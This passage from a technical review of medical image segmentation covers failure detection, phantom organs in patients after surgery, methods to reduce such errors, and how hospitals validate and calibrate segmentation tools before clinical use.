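The table gives the AURC multiplied by 100. The first row approximates the AURC for accepting scans in random order, which equals the average risk. It comes from the ensemble's mean Dice scores in Zenk (2025), *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data*, the thesis that extends the study. All methods use an ensemble of five networks except the two marked otherwise.

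| Method | Brain slices | Brain | Heart | Kidney | COVID-19 | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16 | 20 | 21 | 15 | 36 | 39 |
| Mean entropy | 8.9 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 23.4 |
| Random forest, five features | 7.9 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 25.4 | 36.5 |
| Network that predicts Dice | 9.6 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 9.1 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance (one network) | 13.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
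| Variational autoencoder | 12.0 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| Pairwise Dice (dropout) | 8.1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Pairwise Dice | 7.6 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 24.0 | 23.0 |

Pairwise Dice had the lowest (best) value on every collection. It beat mean entropy by a wide margin on the COVID-19 lesions (24.0 against 33.1) and the kidney tumours (8.4 against 14.3), but only narrowly on the prostate scans (23.0 against 23.4). Both scores rank the same ensemble's masks, so the differences come entirely from the ranking.

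The trained methods were less dependable. The random forest nearly matched pairwise Dice on the brain slices but did little better than random order on the prostate scans, which had only 26 training scans. The thesis tested the effect of training size by cutting the heart collection from 152 scans to 8. Pairwise Dice stayed close to the best possible value, while the random forest, the Dice-predicting network and the Mahalanobis distance fell behind plain mean entropy.

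Detecting unfamiliar scans is a poor substitute for detecting failures. The Mahalanobis distance was the best method on most collections at telling shifted scans from ordinary ones, but it was one of the worst at finding bad masks.

Pairwise Dice remained the best method when Zenk measured risk by surface Dice, used two other network designs, and added datasets of heart ultrasound, retinal scans and photographs of the back of the eye.

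Pairwise Dice did tend to overestimate the true Dice score. The thesis gives both values for one chosen failure in each collection:

| Failure | True Dice | Mean pairwise Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Brain slice | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Brain | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Heart | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| COVID-19 lesions | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Kidney tumour | 0.38 | 0.92 |

A threshold of 0.8 would send all of them to review except the kidney tumour, for which the five networks produced similar, very bad masks. Across the whole kidney collection, the correlation between pairwise and true Dice was 0.67, compared with 0.96 for the heart. The threshold therefore has to be set using outlined scans of the same organ, and a pairwise Dice of 0.9 does not guarantee a true Dice of 0.9.

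### One hospital or several

Zenk and colleagues ranked the test scans from all sources together. Joham and colleagues showed that this can make a detector look better than it is. They trained nnU-Net on prostate MRI from one site and tested it on five others, where its mean Dice score ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. A detector that recognised the site would rank scans from the easy sites above those from the hard ones and get a good AURC, even if it could not pick out the bad masks within any site.

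They therefore also ranked the scans within each site and averaged the results. They report excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the value for a perfect ranking, multiplied by 100. A distance based on whole-image measurements had an excess AURC of 5.5 for the pooled prostate scans but 7.5 within sites. A whole-image distance using DINOv3 had an excess of 7.3 within sites. Adding the mask to the image and giving more weight to the area it covers lowered this to 3.0. A detector evidently needs to use the mask as well as the scan.

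Reverse classification accuracy did best within sites, averaging 2.05 over the prostate scans and a second set of scans of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain. The DINOv3 distance averaged 2.60 and the shape distance 2.70, but neither difference was statistically significant. Pairwise Dice, which did best in the earlier study, had no clear advantage on the prostate scans and a small one on the hippocampus. Reverse classification accuracy failed on brain tumours but worked well on these two structures, whose shape varies much less between patients, which is a reason for caution about using it after surgery.

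### Errors that all the networks share

Agreement among five networks, like agreement between two, can hide an error that they share. In the kidney tumour collection, the ensemble labelled masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney, and its members agreed on the false region. On the prostate scans, many failures came from a coil in the rectum, which the training scans lacked. The coil changed the image so much that the networks drew quite different masks, and their low agreement exposed the failure.

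The networks in Zenk and colleagues' ensembles had the same design and training scans, and differed only in their random starting points. nnU-Net's five cross-validation networks differ slightly more because each trains on a different subset of the same collection, but any two still share three quarters of their training scans. Any kind of anatomy missing from the collection is therefore new to all five.

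Comparing masks from several networks reveals an error only if the networks don't all make it. nnU-Net drew a gallbladder in about 68% of the RAOS patients who had none. If five networks each did so at that rate and their errors were independent, all five would draw the organ in only 15% of these patients (0.68⁵), and their masks would disagree in nearly all the others. If they always erred on the same patients, all five would draw it in 68%, and their masks would never disagree. The true figure lies somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have measured it. Two separately developed tools tended to fail together on mirrored scans, which suggests that shared errors are common when anatomy changes.

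Disagreement can still expose some confident errors, as it did when Hémon and colleagues' network labelled a kidney mass as kidney. Newer methods try to provoke disagreement within a single network. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) replaces the average and spread of the network's internal values with those from training scans, then checks how much the tumour mask changes. This tests whether the mask depends on the scan's appearance, but it doesn't change the anatomy, so it may not help when an organ has been removed.

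Information from outside the segmentation model's training data is more likely to reveal a failure. It could come from the surgical record, a tool trained on different patients, or a network trained to predict Dice scores from flawed masks, some of which show organs the patient doesn't have.

### Detectors on operated patients

As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested a failure detector on scans taken after surgery. Zenk and colleagues compared detectors across changes in scanner, institution and tumour grade and under artificial distortions, while Joham and colleagues studied changes in scanning method and patient population. The ranking that favours pairwise Dice is therefore untested on resected anatomy, and the kidney example gives some reason to doubt that it would hold for phantom organs.

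The test would take little work. An evaluator could run nnU-Net's five cross-validation networks on the 40 RAOS patients without a gallbladder and count how often all five segment one. If nnU-Net again produced 27 phantom gallbladders and pairwise Dice flagged all of them, the upper bound on the miss rate of pairwise Dice would still be 10.5%, by the formula used earlier for test sets.

Any such test should report results for operated and unoperated patients separately, for the same reason that Joham and colleagues separated their sites. If both groups were ranked together, a detector that gave every operated patient a low score would look good because operated patients have worse masks on average. But it would not help a reviewer choose which ten of 50 operated patients to check.

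Until such results exist, it is safer to send every patient with a relevant operation on record for review, whatever the confidence score. The automatic checks are still useful for patients whose operations may be missing from the record, especially if they took place at another hospital.

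## Reducing the failures

Reviewers catch bad masks, but someone then has to repair them, so producing fewer is worthwhile. A developer can train the network on altered anatomy, simulate altered anatomy in the training images, or supply the network with the patient's surgical history. All three require changing the network, so a hospital that uses a closed commercial product can only correct the finished mask, with a program or by hand.

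### Training on patients who have had surgery

The most direct remedy is to label scans of patients who have had surgery and train on them. Luo and colleagues write that learning from difficult cases makes a network more robust, but they trained the seven networks in their main comparison only on patients who had not had surgery. Repeating the few examples already in a training set is easier but less effective. When Rickmann and colleagues repeated the nine training patients who had no gallbladder, the share of UK Biobank participants without a gallbladder in whom the network drew one fell from 26% to 19%, but the share of real gallbladders it missed rose from 10% to 13%.

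The pancreas is a good test of what data from new patients adds. A pancreatoduodenectomy removes the head of the pancreas with the duodenum, gallbladder and bile duct, and a distal pancreatectomy removes the tail. Fluid, abscesses and scar tissue then obscure the landmarks around the remnant. For *MKNet-family architectures for auto-segmentation of the residual pancreas after pancreatic resection* (2025), Böhm, Andel and colleagues collected CT scans of 81 patients, taken less than four weeks after one of these operations. The remnants had a mean volume of 23 ml, compared with 74 ml for the whole pancreas in 82 public scans of people without pancreatic disease.

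They trained eight networks on the 82 ordinary scans, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on postoperative scans. With four-fold cross-validation, each network learned from about 61 operated patients. Three of the eight, the MKNet family, were their own designs, which process the image through parallel chains of convolutions of different lengths. They also ran the published TotalSegmentator without further training. The table gives the results for five of the nine models.

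| Network | Dice, ordinary scans | Dice, after surgery | HD95, ordinary scans | HD95, after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator, not retrained | 0.807 | 0.612 | 8.7 mm | 31.2 mm |
| U-Net | 0.821 | 0.639 | 6.9 mm | 14.9 mm |
| Attention U-Net | 0.831 | 0.660 | 7.1 mm | 13.3 mm |
| MSKNet | 0.822 | 0.644 | 6.7 mm | 12.7 mm |
| MAKNet | 0.816 | 0.649 | 8.0 mm | 11.5 mm |

Fine-tuning improved the Dice score by at most 0.05 over TotalSegmentator, and one of the eight networks scored slightly below it. HD95 improved much more. TotalSegmentator's HD95 was within the range of the other networks on ordinary scans, but about twice that of the worst network on scans taken after surgery. Training on operated patients therefore seems to have prevented the errors furthest from the true surface, but much of the uncertainty about the exact outline remained.

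The organ's smaller size explains only part of the fall in Dice after surgery, because surface Dice also fell, from 0.43 to 0.28 for the Attention U-Net. The remnant is harder to outline, even for a network trained on similar remnants.

The study does not show whether pretraining on ordinary scans helped, because all eight networks were pretrained this way, leaving none trained on the postoperative scans alone for comparison. Pretraining takes little extra work when public scans exist, so there is still little reason to leave it out.

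Ten abdominal radiologists graded MSKNet's masks more favourably than one would expect from the Dice score of 0.64. Going by the most common grade for each mask, 79% needed no changes or only minor ones. But in 30 of the 81 patients, at least one radiologist thought the mask needed no changes while another wanted substantial ones. The masks tended to leave out shrunken, fatty or cystic parts of the pancreas and to include part of the splenic artery or vein. Böhm and colleagues found places where the mask looked more accurate than the reference outline, which jumped between thick slices, so the Dice score probably understates the quality of some masks.

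Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model for Volume Measurement of the Remnant Pancreas After Pancreaticoduodenectomy*, compared six networks by five-fold cross-validation on 1,067 scans of 341 patients after removal of the pancreatic head and 512 scans of 184 patients after removal of the tail. The best purely convolutional network had a Dice score of 0.766 after head removal and 0.809 after tail removal. The Swin U-Net, which uses a transformer to relate distant parts of the image, scored 0.779 and 0.813.

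These scores are well above the 0.66 of the best network in Böhm and colleagues' test. The larger number of patients is the obvious explanation, but there may be others. Böhm and colleagues' scans came from the first weeks after surgery, and many of the patients had suspected complications. Kim and colleagues also had about three scans per patient, so their scores would be too high if scans of the same patient were in both the training and test sets. The two best types of network differed by only about 0.01 in score, which fits Hofmanninger and colleagues' finding that the variety of training scans matters more than the network's design.

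Kim and colleagues want to measure the volume of the remnant, as a guide to how well it will function. A Dice score *D* limits how wrong that volume can be. The mask's volume, divided by the true volume, must lie between

$$\frac{D}{2-D} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2-D}{D}$$

For a score of 0.78, these limits are 0.64 and 1.56, so the volume could be from 36% too small to 56% too large. Most errors will be smaller because missing and extra tissue partly cancel, but a score of 0.78 is not high enough to trust a single patient's volume without looking at the mask.

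### A separate network for one operation

A network cannot hallucinate an organ it has no label for. Kamtam, Facchi and colleagues (2026) used this constraint in *Deep-learning based quantitative evaluation of postoperative atelectasis following right upper lobectomy*, a study of how far the middle lobe had collapsed six months after surgeons removed the right upper lobe. One nnU-Net outlined all five lobes on preoperative scans. Another, for postoperative scans, had labels only for the right middle lobe, the right lower lobe, the left lung and the background.

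The postoperative network was trained on 65 scans and had a mean Dice score of 0.99 on 17 others. Its score for the middle lobe, usually the hardest to segment, was 0.98. A lung is much easier to outline than a pancreas because air contrasts strongly with the tissue around it. The network also had to find only one fissure, between the two remaining right lobes.

The test provides little evidence about the patients who matter most, those whose middle lobe had a collapsed segment or worse. Only eight of the 236 patients were in this group, so 17 randomly chosen scans would include fewer than one of them on average. All the scans also came from one hospital. The preoperative network's mean Dice score fell from 0.98 on its own test scans to 0.92 on a public set of 55 scans with varied disease. No public set exists for lungs without a right upper lobe, so it is unknown how much the postoperative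 network's score would fall.

Kamtam and colleagues also ran the network on all 236 patients and inspected every mask. They excluded eight scans with fluid or air around the lung, or similar problems, and corrected 16 masks by hand (6.8%). But 65 of the 236 scans had been used for training, and networks usually make fewer errors on training scans, so the rate for new patients could be nearer 10%. The corrections were substantial, with a median Dice score of 0.85 between the original and corrected masks.

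Training each lobe network took about 42 hours on one high-end graphics card. Outlining the 82 scans probably cost more than the training, and a hospital would have to repeat the outlining for every operation it wanted to cover. Someone also has to choose the correct network for each patient. If the postoperative network is used on a patient who still has the right upper lobe, it will either label that lobe as something else or leave it out.

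Data cleaning can undo efforts to include altered anatomy in training data. Kamtam and colleagues trained the preoperative network partly on Amini and Klein's public collection of chest scans, but dropped 19 of its 100 scans because the outlines of one or more lobes were missing. Many patients in that collection had a removed or collapsed lobe, so this exclusion probably discarded the scans that could have taught the network that a lobe may be absent.

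### Pasting and removing organs in training images

Simulation needs no new patients or outlines. *Semantic segmentation of surgical hyperspectral images under geometric domain shifts* (Sellner, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2023) tested it on camera images of open surgery in pigs. The method, organ transplantation, copies all of an organ's pixels and their labels from one training image into another. The organ keeps its shape and texture but appears next to unusual neighbours, so the network cannot rely on its position.

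They had 600 images from 33 pigs with outlines of 18 tissues. The camera was hyperspectral, meaning that it recorded 100 bands of light instead of the usual three, and they reconstructed ordinary colour images from the same data. They tested the networks on three kinds of altered scene:

- an organ on its own, with everything else edited out or covered by surgical cloth
- an organ removed, with its pixels replaced by zeros or by background
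- organs partly hidden, for example by a gloved hand

Networks trained without organ transplantation had a mean Dice score of 0.83 on ordinary colour images and 0.86 on ordinary hyperspectral images. In the altered scenes, these scores fell by up to 46% and 45% respectively. Removing the liver lowered the gallbladder's score by 63%, so the network evidently used the liver to find the gallbladder. Training with organ transplantation raised scores in the altered scenes by 9% to 67% for colour images and 9% to 90% for hyperspectral images. It ranked first in all six altered test sets, ahead of methods that black out parts of the image or swap rectangles between images, and slightly improved scores on ordinary images.

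The study also checked whether simulated tests predict real ones. For isolated organs, organ transplantation raised the Dice score by 57% (hyperspectral) and 61% (colour) in edited images, and by 50% and 46% in real images with the rest of the abdomen covered by cloth. The simulated and real results agree well, but this comparison covers only isolated organs. The study only simulated organ removal, because real operations would have required too many animals.

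Sellner and colleagues' removal test scored only the organs that remained after a neighbour had disappeared. It did not measure whether the network hallucinated the missing organ. Organ transplantation should make a network better at finding a displaced kidney, but the test does not show whether it stops the network from drawing a kidney in an empty space.

Organ transplantation may also help less on CT. It makes the network rely more on what tissue looks like and less on where it lies. The hyperspectral network outperformed the colour network in the altered scenes, and Sellner and colleagues conclude that spectral information is crucial when there is little context. A CT scan has only one number per voxel, which may not distinguish a fatty liver from a kidney, so a network that had learned to ignore position could do worse on such a scan.

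Newer work has applied pasting to CT for a different purpose, to train a network when only a few scans have outlines. In *Anatomy-Aware Pseudo-Labels and Homotopy-Annealed Hausdorff Supervision for Semi-Supervised Pancreas Segmentation*, Kheyrkhah, Saleknia and colleagues (2026) trained a pancreas network on 12 outlined scans and 50 without outlines. During training, they cut a block from the edge of an outlined pancreas and pasted it with its label into a scan without outlines. On 20 test scans, pasting raised the mean Dice score from 0.818 to 0.844.

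They also found that pasting larger blocks can worsen segmentation. Increasing the share of each image that the pasted block covered from 23% to 45% lowered the Dice score slightly and raised HD95 from 6.8 to 10.3 voxels in one of their two networks. Whether the block came from the organ's surface or a random place made little difference. Their test patients had ordinary pancreases, so the experiment did not test the effect on surgically altered ones. They have set aside 200 scans of shrunken pancreases for testing but have not yet reported results on them.

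As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained a CT or MRI network on scans with digitally removed organs and then tested it on patients who had actually lost those organs. The gallbladder would be the easiest organ to start with. The main risk is that the network learns to recognise traces of the editing and still marks a gallbladder in patients who have none. If similar edits were also made elsewhere in scans of people who have a gallbladder, those traces would no longer indicate a missing one.

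### Supplying the surgical history

Rickmann and colleagues' HALOS uses information about whether the patient still has the organ, which a reviewer would look up first. It adds two parts to a U-Net of the kind nnU-Net configures.

One part is a classifier that estimates whether the organ is present. It takes the feature maps from deep in the encoder, applies another block of convolutions, averages each resulting map to a single number, and combines these numbers into a probability. Training the classifier requires no outlines, only a yes or no from the patient's record. Rickmann and colleagues could therefore use 1,248 UK Biobank scans to train and validate it, 349 of them from people without a gallbladder, although they had only 42 outlined scans for training the segmentation. The classifier and the segmentation share the encoder, and the total loss is a weighted sum:

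$$L = \lambda L_{seg} + (1-\lambda) L_{class}$$

The other part feeds the answer into the decoder. At the bottom of the U-Net and again at each step of the decoder, a small network looks at a feature map *F* and the presence value, and computes a scale α and a shift β for that map. It then changes every value in the map:

$$F' = \alpha F + \beta$$

Suppose one map has high values wherever the tissue looks like gallbladder. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the map unchanged, while setting both to 0 makes the whole map zero, so the later layers lose the evidence for a gallbladder. In practice, training determines the values of α and β, and the information is probably spread over many maps, but the network can suppress it in the same way. The presence value comes from the surgical record during training. Afterwards it can come from the record or, if there is none, from the classifier.

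The table gives the results on the UK Biobank test scans, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Phantom gallbladders in 352 people without one | Missed gallbladders in 600 people with one |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net design | 91 (26%) | 63 (10%) |
| Same, with phantoms deleted using the record | 0 | 63 (10%) |
| Classifier added, but not connected to the decoder | 53 (15%) | 53 (9%) |
| HALOS, using its own classifier | 11 (3.1%) | 58 (10%) |
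| HALOS, using the record | 2 (0.6%) | 35 (6%) |

Adding the classifier alone removed fewer than half of the phantoms, although its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without a gallbladder) was 0.90. Most of the improvement came from passing its prediction to the decoder. Other changes did not help, and a version of the Dice loss that earlier research had recommended for missing organs raised the phantom rate to 38%.

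Using the patient's record to delete the phantom needs no new network and reduces the phantom rate to 0% by definition, which is better than HALOS. However, it can leave a hole in the liver mask. Each voxel has only one label, so a phantom gallbladder inside the liver takes voxels from the liver, and deleting the phantom turns them into background. The gallbladder normally lies in a hollow on the underside of the liver, which is why Rickmann and colleagues found many phantoms wholly or partly inside the liver.

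A hole of 10 ml in a liver of 1,860 ml lowers the Dice score by only 0.003, and the liver scored 0.94 with either method. The hole matters more to a person or program interpreting the mask, since reviewers take holes in liver masks as a sign of a missed tumour. Anyone with access to the network's probabilities could avoid it by removing the gallbladder class and giving each voxel labelled gallbladder its next most probable label. A voxel with probabilities of 0.5 for gallbladder, 0.4 for liver and 0.1 for background would then become liver. Rickmann and colleagues did not test this, but it would take almost no extra work.

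HALOS also missed fewer gallbladders in people who still have one, 6% instead of 10% when the record confirmed that the organ was there. In a general population, this prevents more errors than the reduction in phantoms does. Among 1,000 people at the UK Biobank's rate of surgery, 37 have no gallbladder and 963 have one. The nnU-Net design would draw about 10 phantom gallbladders and miss about 101 real ones, whereas HALOS with records would draw less than one phantom and miss about 57.

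The results for kidneys were much weaker because so few patients lacked one. Rickmann and colleagues had six training scans without a left kidney and two without a right one. On the test scans, the nnU-Net design drew a phantom in 20% of the cases without a left kidney and in all of those without a right one. HALOS lowered these rates to 0% and 70%, and its phantoms on the right were much smaller. The test included only four people without a left kidney and two without a right one, so the exact rates are unreliable. The classifier's balanced accuracy for the right kidney is more informative, at 0.58 compared with 0.50 for guessing. Labels that are easy to make do not remove the need for patients, and the classifier had only five without a right kidney for training and validation.

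All of this evidence comes from MRI scans of volunteers in population studies. Hospital patients are more likely to have several alterations at once, and their records are less complete. A wrong record would push HALOS towards a wrong segmentation, so a hospital using it would do well to run the classifier too and review any scan where the classifier disagrees with the record.

### Deleting fragments

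nnU-Net's built-in clean-up step, which removes small disconnected pieces, helps when the organ is a single object and the pieces are false, but does harm when they are real. Suppose a tumour has two parts of 6 ml and 4 ml, and the network finds 5 ml of the first and 3 ml of the second. The Dice score is 2 × 8 / (8 + 10) = 0.89. Keeping only the largest piece lowers it to 2 × 5 / (5 + 10) = 0.67.

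Ahmed and colleagues tested fragment removal on the worst masks, using the 60 lowest-scoring cases from each of three collections of brain tumour scans. They compared it with two other corrections, one that removed uncertain voxels and one that adjusted internal features they had identified with a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the mean Dice scores.

| Correction | Adults | Children | Sub-Saharan Africa |
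|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.588 | 0.592 |
| Small fragments removed | 0.257 | 0.474 | 0.557 |
| Uncertain voxels removed | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.564 |
| Internal features adjusted | 0.430 | 0.620 | 0.638 |

Removing fragments hardly changed the adults' scores but lowered the children's by 0.11, which suggests that many of the deleted fragments were real tumour. Deletion can remove false tissue but cannot restore missing tissue. Adjusting the features can do both, though this test again used the reference outlines to set the size of the adjustment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting the size from signals that need no outline, such as the entropy of the mask or how well it agrees across altered copies of the scan. They have not tested this, and it may not always work, given the confident errors described earlier.

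Deleting fragments is safer for the pancreas, which is normally a single piece, but it achieves little. Kheyrkhah and colleagues quote an earlier result in which it raised the mean Dice score only from 0.818 to 0.820 and lowered HD95 from 5.7 to 5.3 voxels. Their own method removes fragments during training instead. It trains two networks that learn from each other's masks on scans without outlines. If one network's mask contains a fragment smaller than half the largest piece, the method labels that fragment as background before the other network learns from it. This alone raised the Dice score to 0.833, but adding it to pasting raised the score only from 0.8437 to 0.8439.

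They also checked the fragments the rule rejected. In the smaller of their two main collections, 11% overlapped the real pancreas. These fragments lay a median of 7 voxels from the main piece, compared with 22 voxels for the false ones. A clean-up program that considers distance as well as size would therefore probably remove less real tissue.

Surgery can invalidate the rule's assumption that an organ is in one piece. A central pancreatectomy removes the middle of the pancreas and leaves two pieces, so a program that keeps only the larger one would delete the other. Hospitals should therefore be able to turn the rule off for particular patients.

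### Pulling masks towards a normal shape

A more ambitious correction replaces an implausible mask with the nearest plausible one. *Post-DAE* (Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues, 2020) does this with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore damaged inputs. It was trained to reconstruct expert masks of lungs and hearts that had been damaged by adding and removing random shapes, thinning or thickening the masks, and scrambling the pixels near their borders. The network compresses a lung mask of about a million pixels into 512 numbers, which is enough to represent the usual shapes of lungs but not arbitrary ones.

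The method needs only masks, not the scans they came from, so it can repair the output of any software. It took 0.76 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. On chest X-rays, it raised the mean Dice score of a weak method for outlining the lungs from 0.78 to 0.87 and cut the Hausdorff distance by about two thirds. For a better method that outlined the lungs and heart, the correction lowered the Dice score slightly, from 0.956 to 0.951, but still removed stray patches and reduced the Hausdorff distance.

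Larrazabal and colleagues also tested the method on diseased lungs, using X-rays of 38 patients with tuberculosis. Each X-ray had two expert masks, one covering only the air-filled part of the lung and the other covering the whole lung as it would normally look, including parts hidden by fluid. The autoencoder moved the air-only masks towards the normal shape, but it could not restore the whole outline in extreme cases, where much of the lung was missing from the mask.

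Whether this is a repair or an error depends on the purpose. The change helps when searching the whole lung for disease, but it makes the volume too large when measuring aerated lung. The autoencoder cannot adapt to the patient because it does not use the scan, so it cannot distinguish a gap left by a network's mistake from one left by surgery. It would probably add tissue that is not there to a correct mask of a lung after lobectomy. Older methods that relied on standard shapes had a similar weakness. According to *LobePrior segments lung lobes on computed tomography images*, they worked well on scans with preserved anatomy but got much worse when disease had deformed the lungs.

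Shape constraints can also be built into the network. *Towards Robust Cardiac Segmentation using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Van De Vyver, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a network for heart ultrasound that predicts the positions of 107 points on the outlines instead of labelling pixels. Of these, 43 trace the inside of the left ventricle, 43 the outside of its muscular wall and 21 the left atrium. In one version, the network predicts the wall's thickness at each inner point, so the outer surface can never fall inside the inner one.

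This eliminated the anatomically impossible shapes that a U-Net sometimes produced, such as a wall with gaps or several separate atria. It did not improve the Dice score or the Hausdorff distance, because impossible shapes were rare and often small, so they had little effect on the averages.

The same constraint is a disadvantage when an organ is absent. A network that always predicts 107 points draws every structure, so its hallucination rate would be 100% unless a separate step first checked whether the organ was present. It also draws each structure as one piece with a standard layout, which prevents some errors but also excludes some real anatomy. Shape constraints therefore suit organs that vary little between patients, and a hospital should not apply them to patients whose anatomy is known to be unusual.

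### Correcting the mask by hand

A person can correct errors that no program detects, because they can read the surgical report and look at the scan. The simplest tools are a digital brush and eraser, but they save little time on a fragmented mask. Interactive segmentation reduces the work by letting a network carry out each correction. The user clicks on a voxel that the mask missed or wrongly included, and the network redraws the mask in three dimensions, using the scan and the clicks as input. nnInteractive, which the group behind nnU-Net released in 2025, also accepts scribbles, boxes and rough outlines.

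Correcting a mask with clicks suits altered anatomy well in principle. A click inside a leak supplies information that the training scans lacked, and one click may correct dozens of slices. But the network that redraws the mask has the same limits as any other. If the liver and kidney have the same density, a click in the kidney may remove too little or too much, and the user has to add more clicks. Published evidence on how many clicks are needed after abdominal surgery seems to be lacking, so a hospital should time the work on its own patients before assuming that the method saves time.

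Checking and correcting masks also takes work on every scan, unlike training. If 10% of masks need correction, as Kamtam and colleagues' experience suggests for one type of lung surgery, the workload is manageable, but someone still has to inspect the other 90%. The standard for correction is uncertain as well, since Böhm and colleagues' radiologists often disagreed about whether the same mask needed any change. A written rule, such as correcting any error that would change the volume by more than 10%, would make the decision more consistent.

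Corrected masks can then serve as training data, so the first remedy takes less work over time. Böhm and colleagues intended their network partly as a starting point for outlining more postoperative scans, and eight of their ten radiologists said they would be likely to use it that way. The corrected masks should include those of patients in whom the network failed completely. If staff correct only the masks that are quick to repair, the hardest anatomy will stay as rare in the new training set as it was in the old one.

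## Deciding whether a tool may be used at a new hospital

A hospital can buy a segmentation tool, download one or train its own. In each case its staff have to decide which patients they may use it on. A good score elsewhere does not settle this, because scanners, outlining conventions and patients differ between hospitals. The decision has five steps:

1. State what the masks are for and which patients to exclude.
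2. Test the tool on local scans.
3. Set a limit on the error for each organ.
4. Decide who reviews which masks.
5. Repeat the test after every software update.

### Guidance from professional bodies

Radiotherapy has detailed guidance on these steps. The broadest document is *A Joint Estro and Aapm Guideline for Development, Clinical Validation and Reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and Brock, 2024), from the European radiotherapy society (ESTRO) and the American association of medical physicists (AAPM). It presents 19 statements on AI models in radiotherapy. No replacement seems to have appeared by December 2026, and *ROECSG report*, a survey from October of that year, still names the guideline as the framework for putting such models into use.

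Newer documents address parts of the same topic. AAPM (2025) advises physicists on how to independently check "black box" systems. *AID-RT* provides a template for developers to record a model's training data, scope and limits. According to ASTROnews (2026), the American Society for Radiation Oncology has set up a task force to write recommendations on testing and monitoring AI tools.

The most practical advice for a single department is in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), which is written for British clinicians and also covers regulation. In September 2023 NICE, which advises the health service in England, approved nine companies' outlining products on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the outlines before use. Whoever approves an outline is responsible for it. Open-source tools do not carry the CE mark that shows conformity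 with European device rules, so a hospital may have to obtain regulatory approval for one before using it on patients.

The Royal College gives no pass mark, because experts have not agreed on which scores are acceptable. Fan and colleagues also call acceptance criteria underdeveloped. Each hospital therefore has to set its own criteria.

### The intended use and the excluded patients

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends a written scope of use that names the structures, scan protocols, treatments and patient groups for which the hospital has tested the tool. The scope should also list exclusions, such as patients with artificial hips, pacemakers or previous surgery. The hospital should include some of these patients in its test, so that it bases exclusions on the tool's failures rather than on guesses.

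It helps to ask the vendor what the training scans looked like. The Royal College advises that the training data should resemble the hospital's own in patients' age, body size, previous surgery and metal implants, and in scan type and outlining protocol. If a vendor does not know whether any training patient had lost a kidney, it is safest to assume that none had.

A hospital that excludes some patients from a tool's use needs a way to enforce the exclusion, because many departments run the software automatically on every new scan, and a mask for an excluded patient looks the same as any other. A program that checks the surgical record and withholds or labels the mask would be more dependable than an instruction in a manual. Staff also have to keep practising manual outlining, since excluded patients still need outlines.

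### Testing on local scans

The Royal College recommends testing at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including some with unusual body size, previous surgery, metal or missing contrast agent. It notes that 20 cases will usually reveal a tool that is generally poor on an organ, but may miss one that fails badly in a few patients. Even if all 20 masks are perfect, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, by the formula used earlier for test sets. If three of the 20 patients had had surgery, the failure rate among operated patients could be as high as 63%. Twenty cases are therefore a minimum for ordinary patients and provide little evidence about operated ones.

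The reference outlines should be either consensus outlines or clinical outlines that at least two independent clinicians have checked. The Royal College also recommends combining scores with dose calculations, timing and visual inspection. Visual inspection can catch errors that scores miss. In Tozuka and colleagues' study, the lung mask of one patient with a collapsed lung scored well but failed the reviewers' inspection.

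*Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The team ran the outlining models in RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, on 95 patients. They accepted the abdominal models, which had a mean Dice score of 0.95 or 0.96 for the liver, spleen and each kidney. They rejected the breast model, which had a mean score of 0.66 and outlined one patient's shoulder as the right breast. They suspect that the low scores came mainly from a difference in outlining conventions, but the hospital would have had to redraw the outlines whatever the cause.

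The patients were randomly selected, and all had preoperative anatomy. The abdominal result therefore supports using the tool on ordinary patients at that hospital, but it provides no evidence about patients who have lost an organ.

### A guaranteed limit on the missed fraction

A hospital might decide that masks of the right kidney may miss at most 10% of the organ on average. Conformal risk control is a way to choose the network's probability threshold so that this limit comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires the network's probabilities and a calibration set, which is a group of local scans with reference outlines. Lowering the threshold can only add voxels to a mask, so the missed fraction can only fall or stay the same. The method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

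$$\frac{n\hat{R} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here *n* is the number of calibration scans, *R̂* is their average missed fraction and α is the limit. The added 1 stands for the next patient, for whom the rule assumes a complete miss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold of 0.3 misses 8% of the kidney on average and a threshold of 0.1 misses 5%. With 25 calibration scans, the left side of the formula is 11.5% at 0.3 and 8.7% at 0.1, so only the lower threshold meets a 10% limit. With 100 scans, the left side is 8.9% at 0.3, so the higher threshold also passes. A larger calibration set therefore allows a higher threshold, which adds less false tissue to the mask.

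The guarantee holds only if the calibration patients and the next patient are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the next one. If someone already knew the next patient's missed fraction at every threshold, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average over all *n* + 1 patients stays within the limit. Since the next patient is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, that patient's expected missed fraction would also be within the limit. Nobody knows that fraction in advance, so the rule uses the worst possible value, 1. This gives the same threshold or a lower one, so the limit still holds.

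Even if the masks miss nothing on the calibration scans, the left side is still 1/(*n* + 1). *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the resulting minimum number of calibration scans for limiting the missed fraction as 1/α − 1, which is 9 scans for a 10% limit and 19 for a 5% limit.

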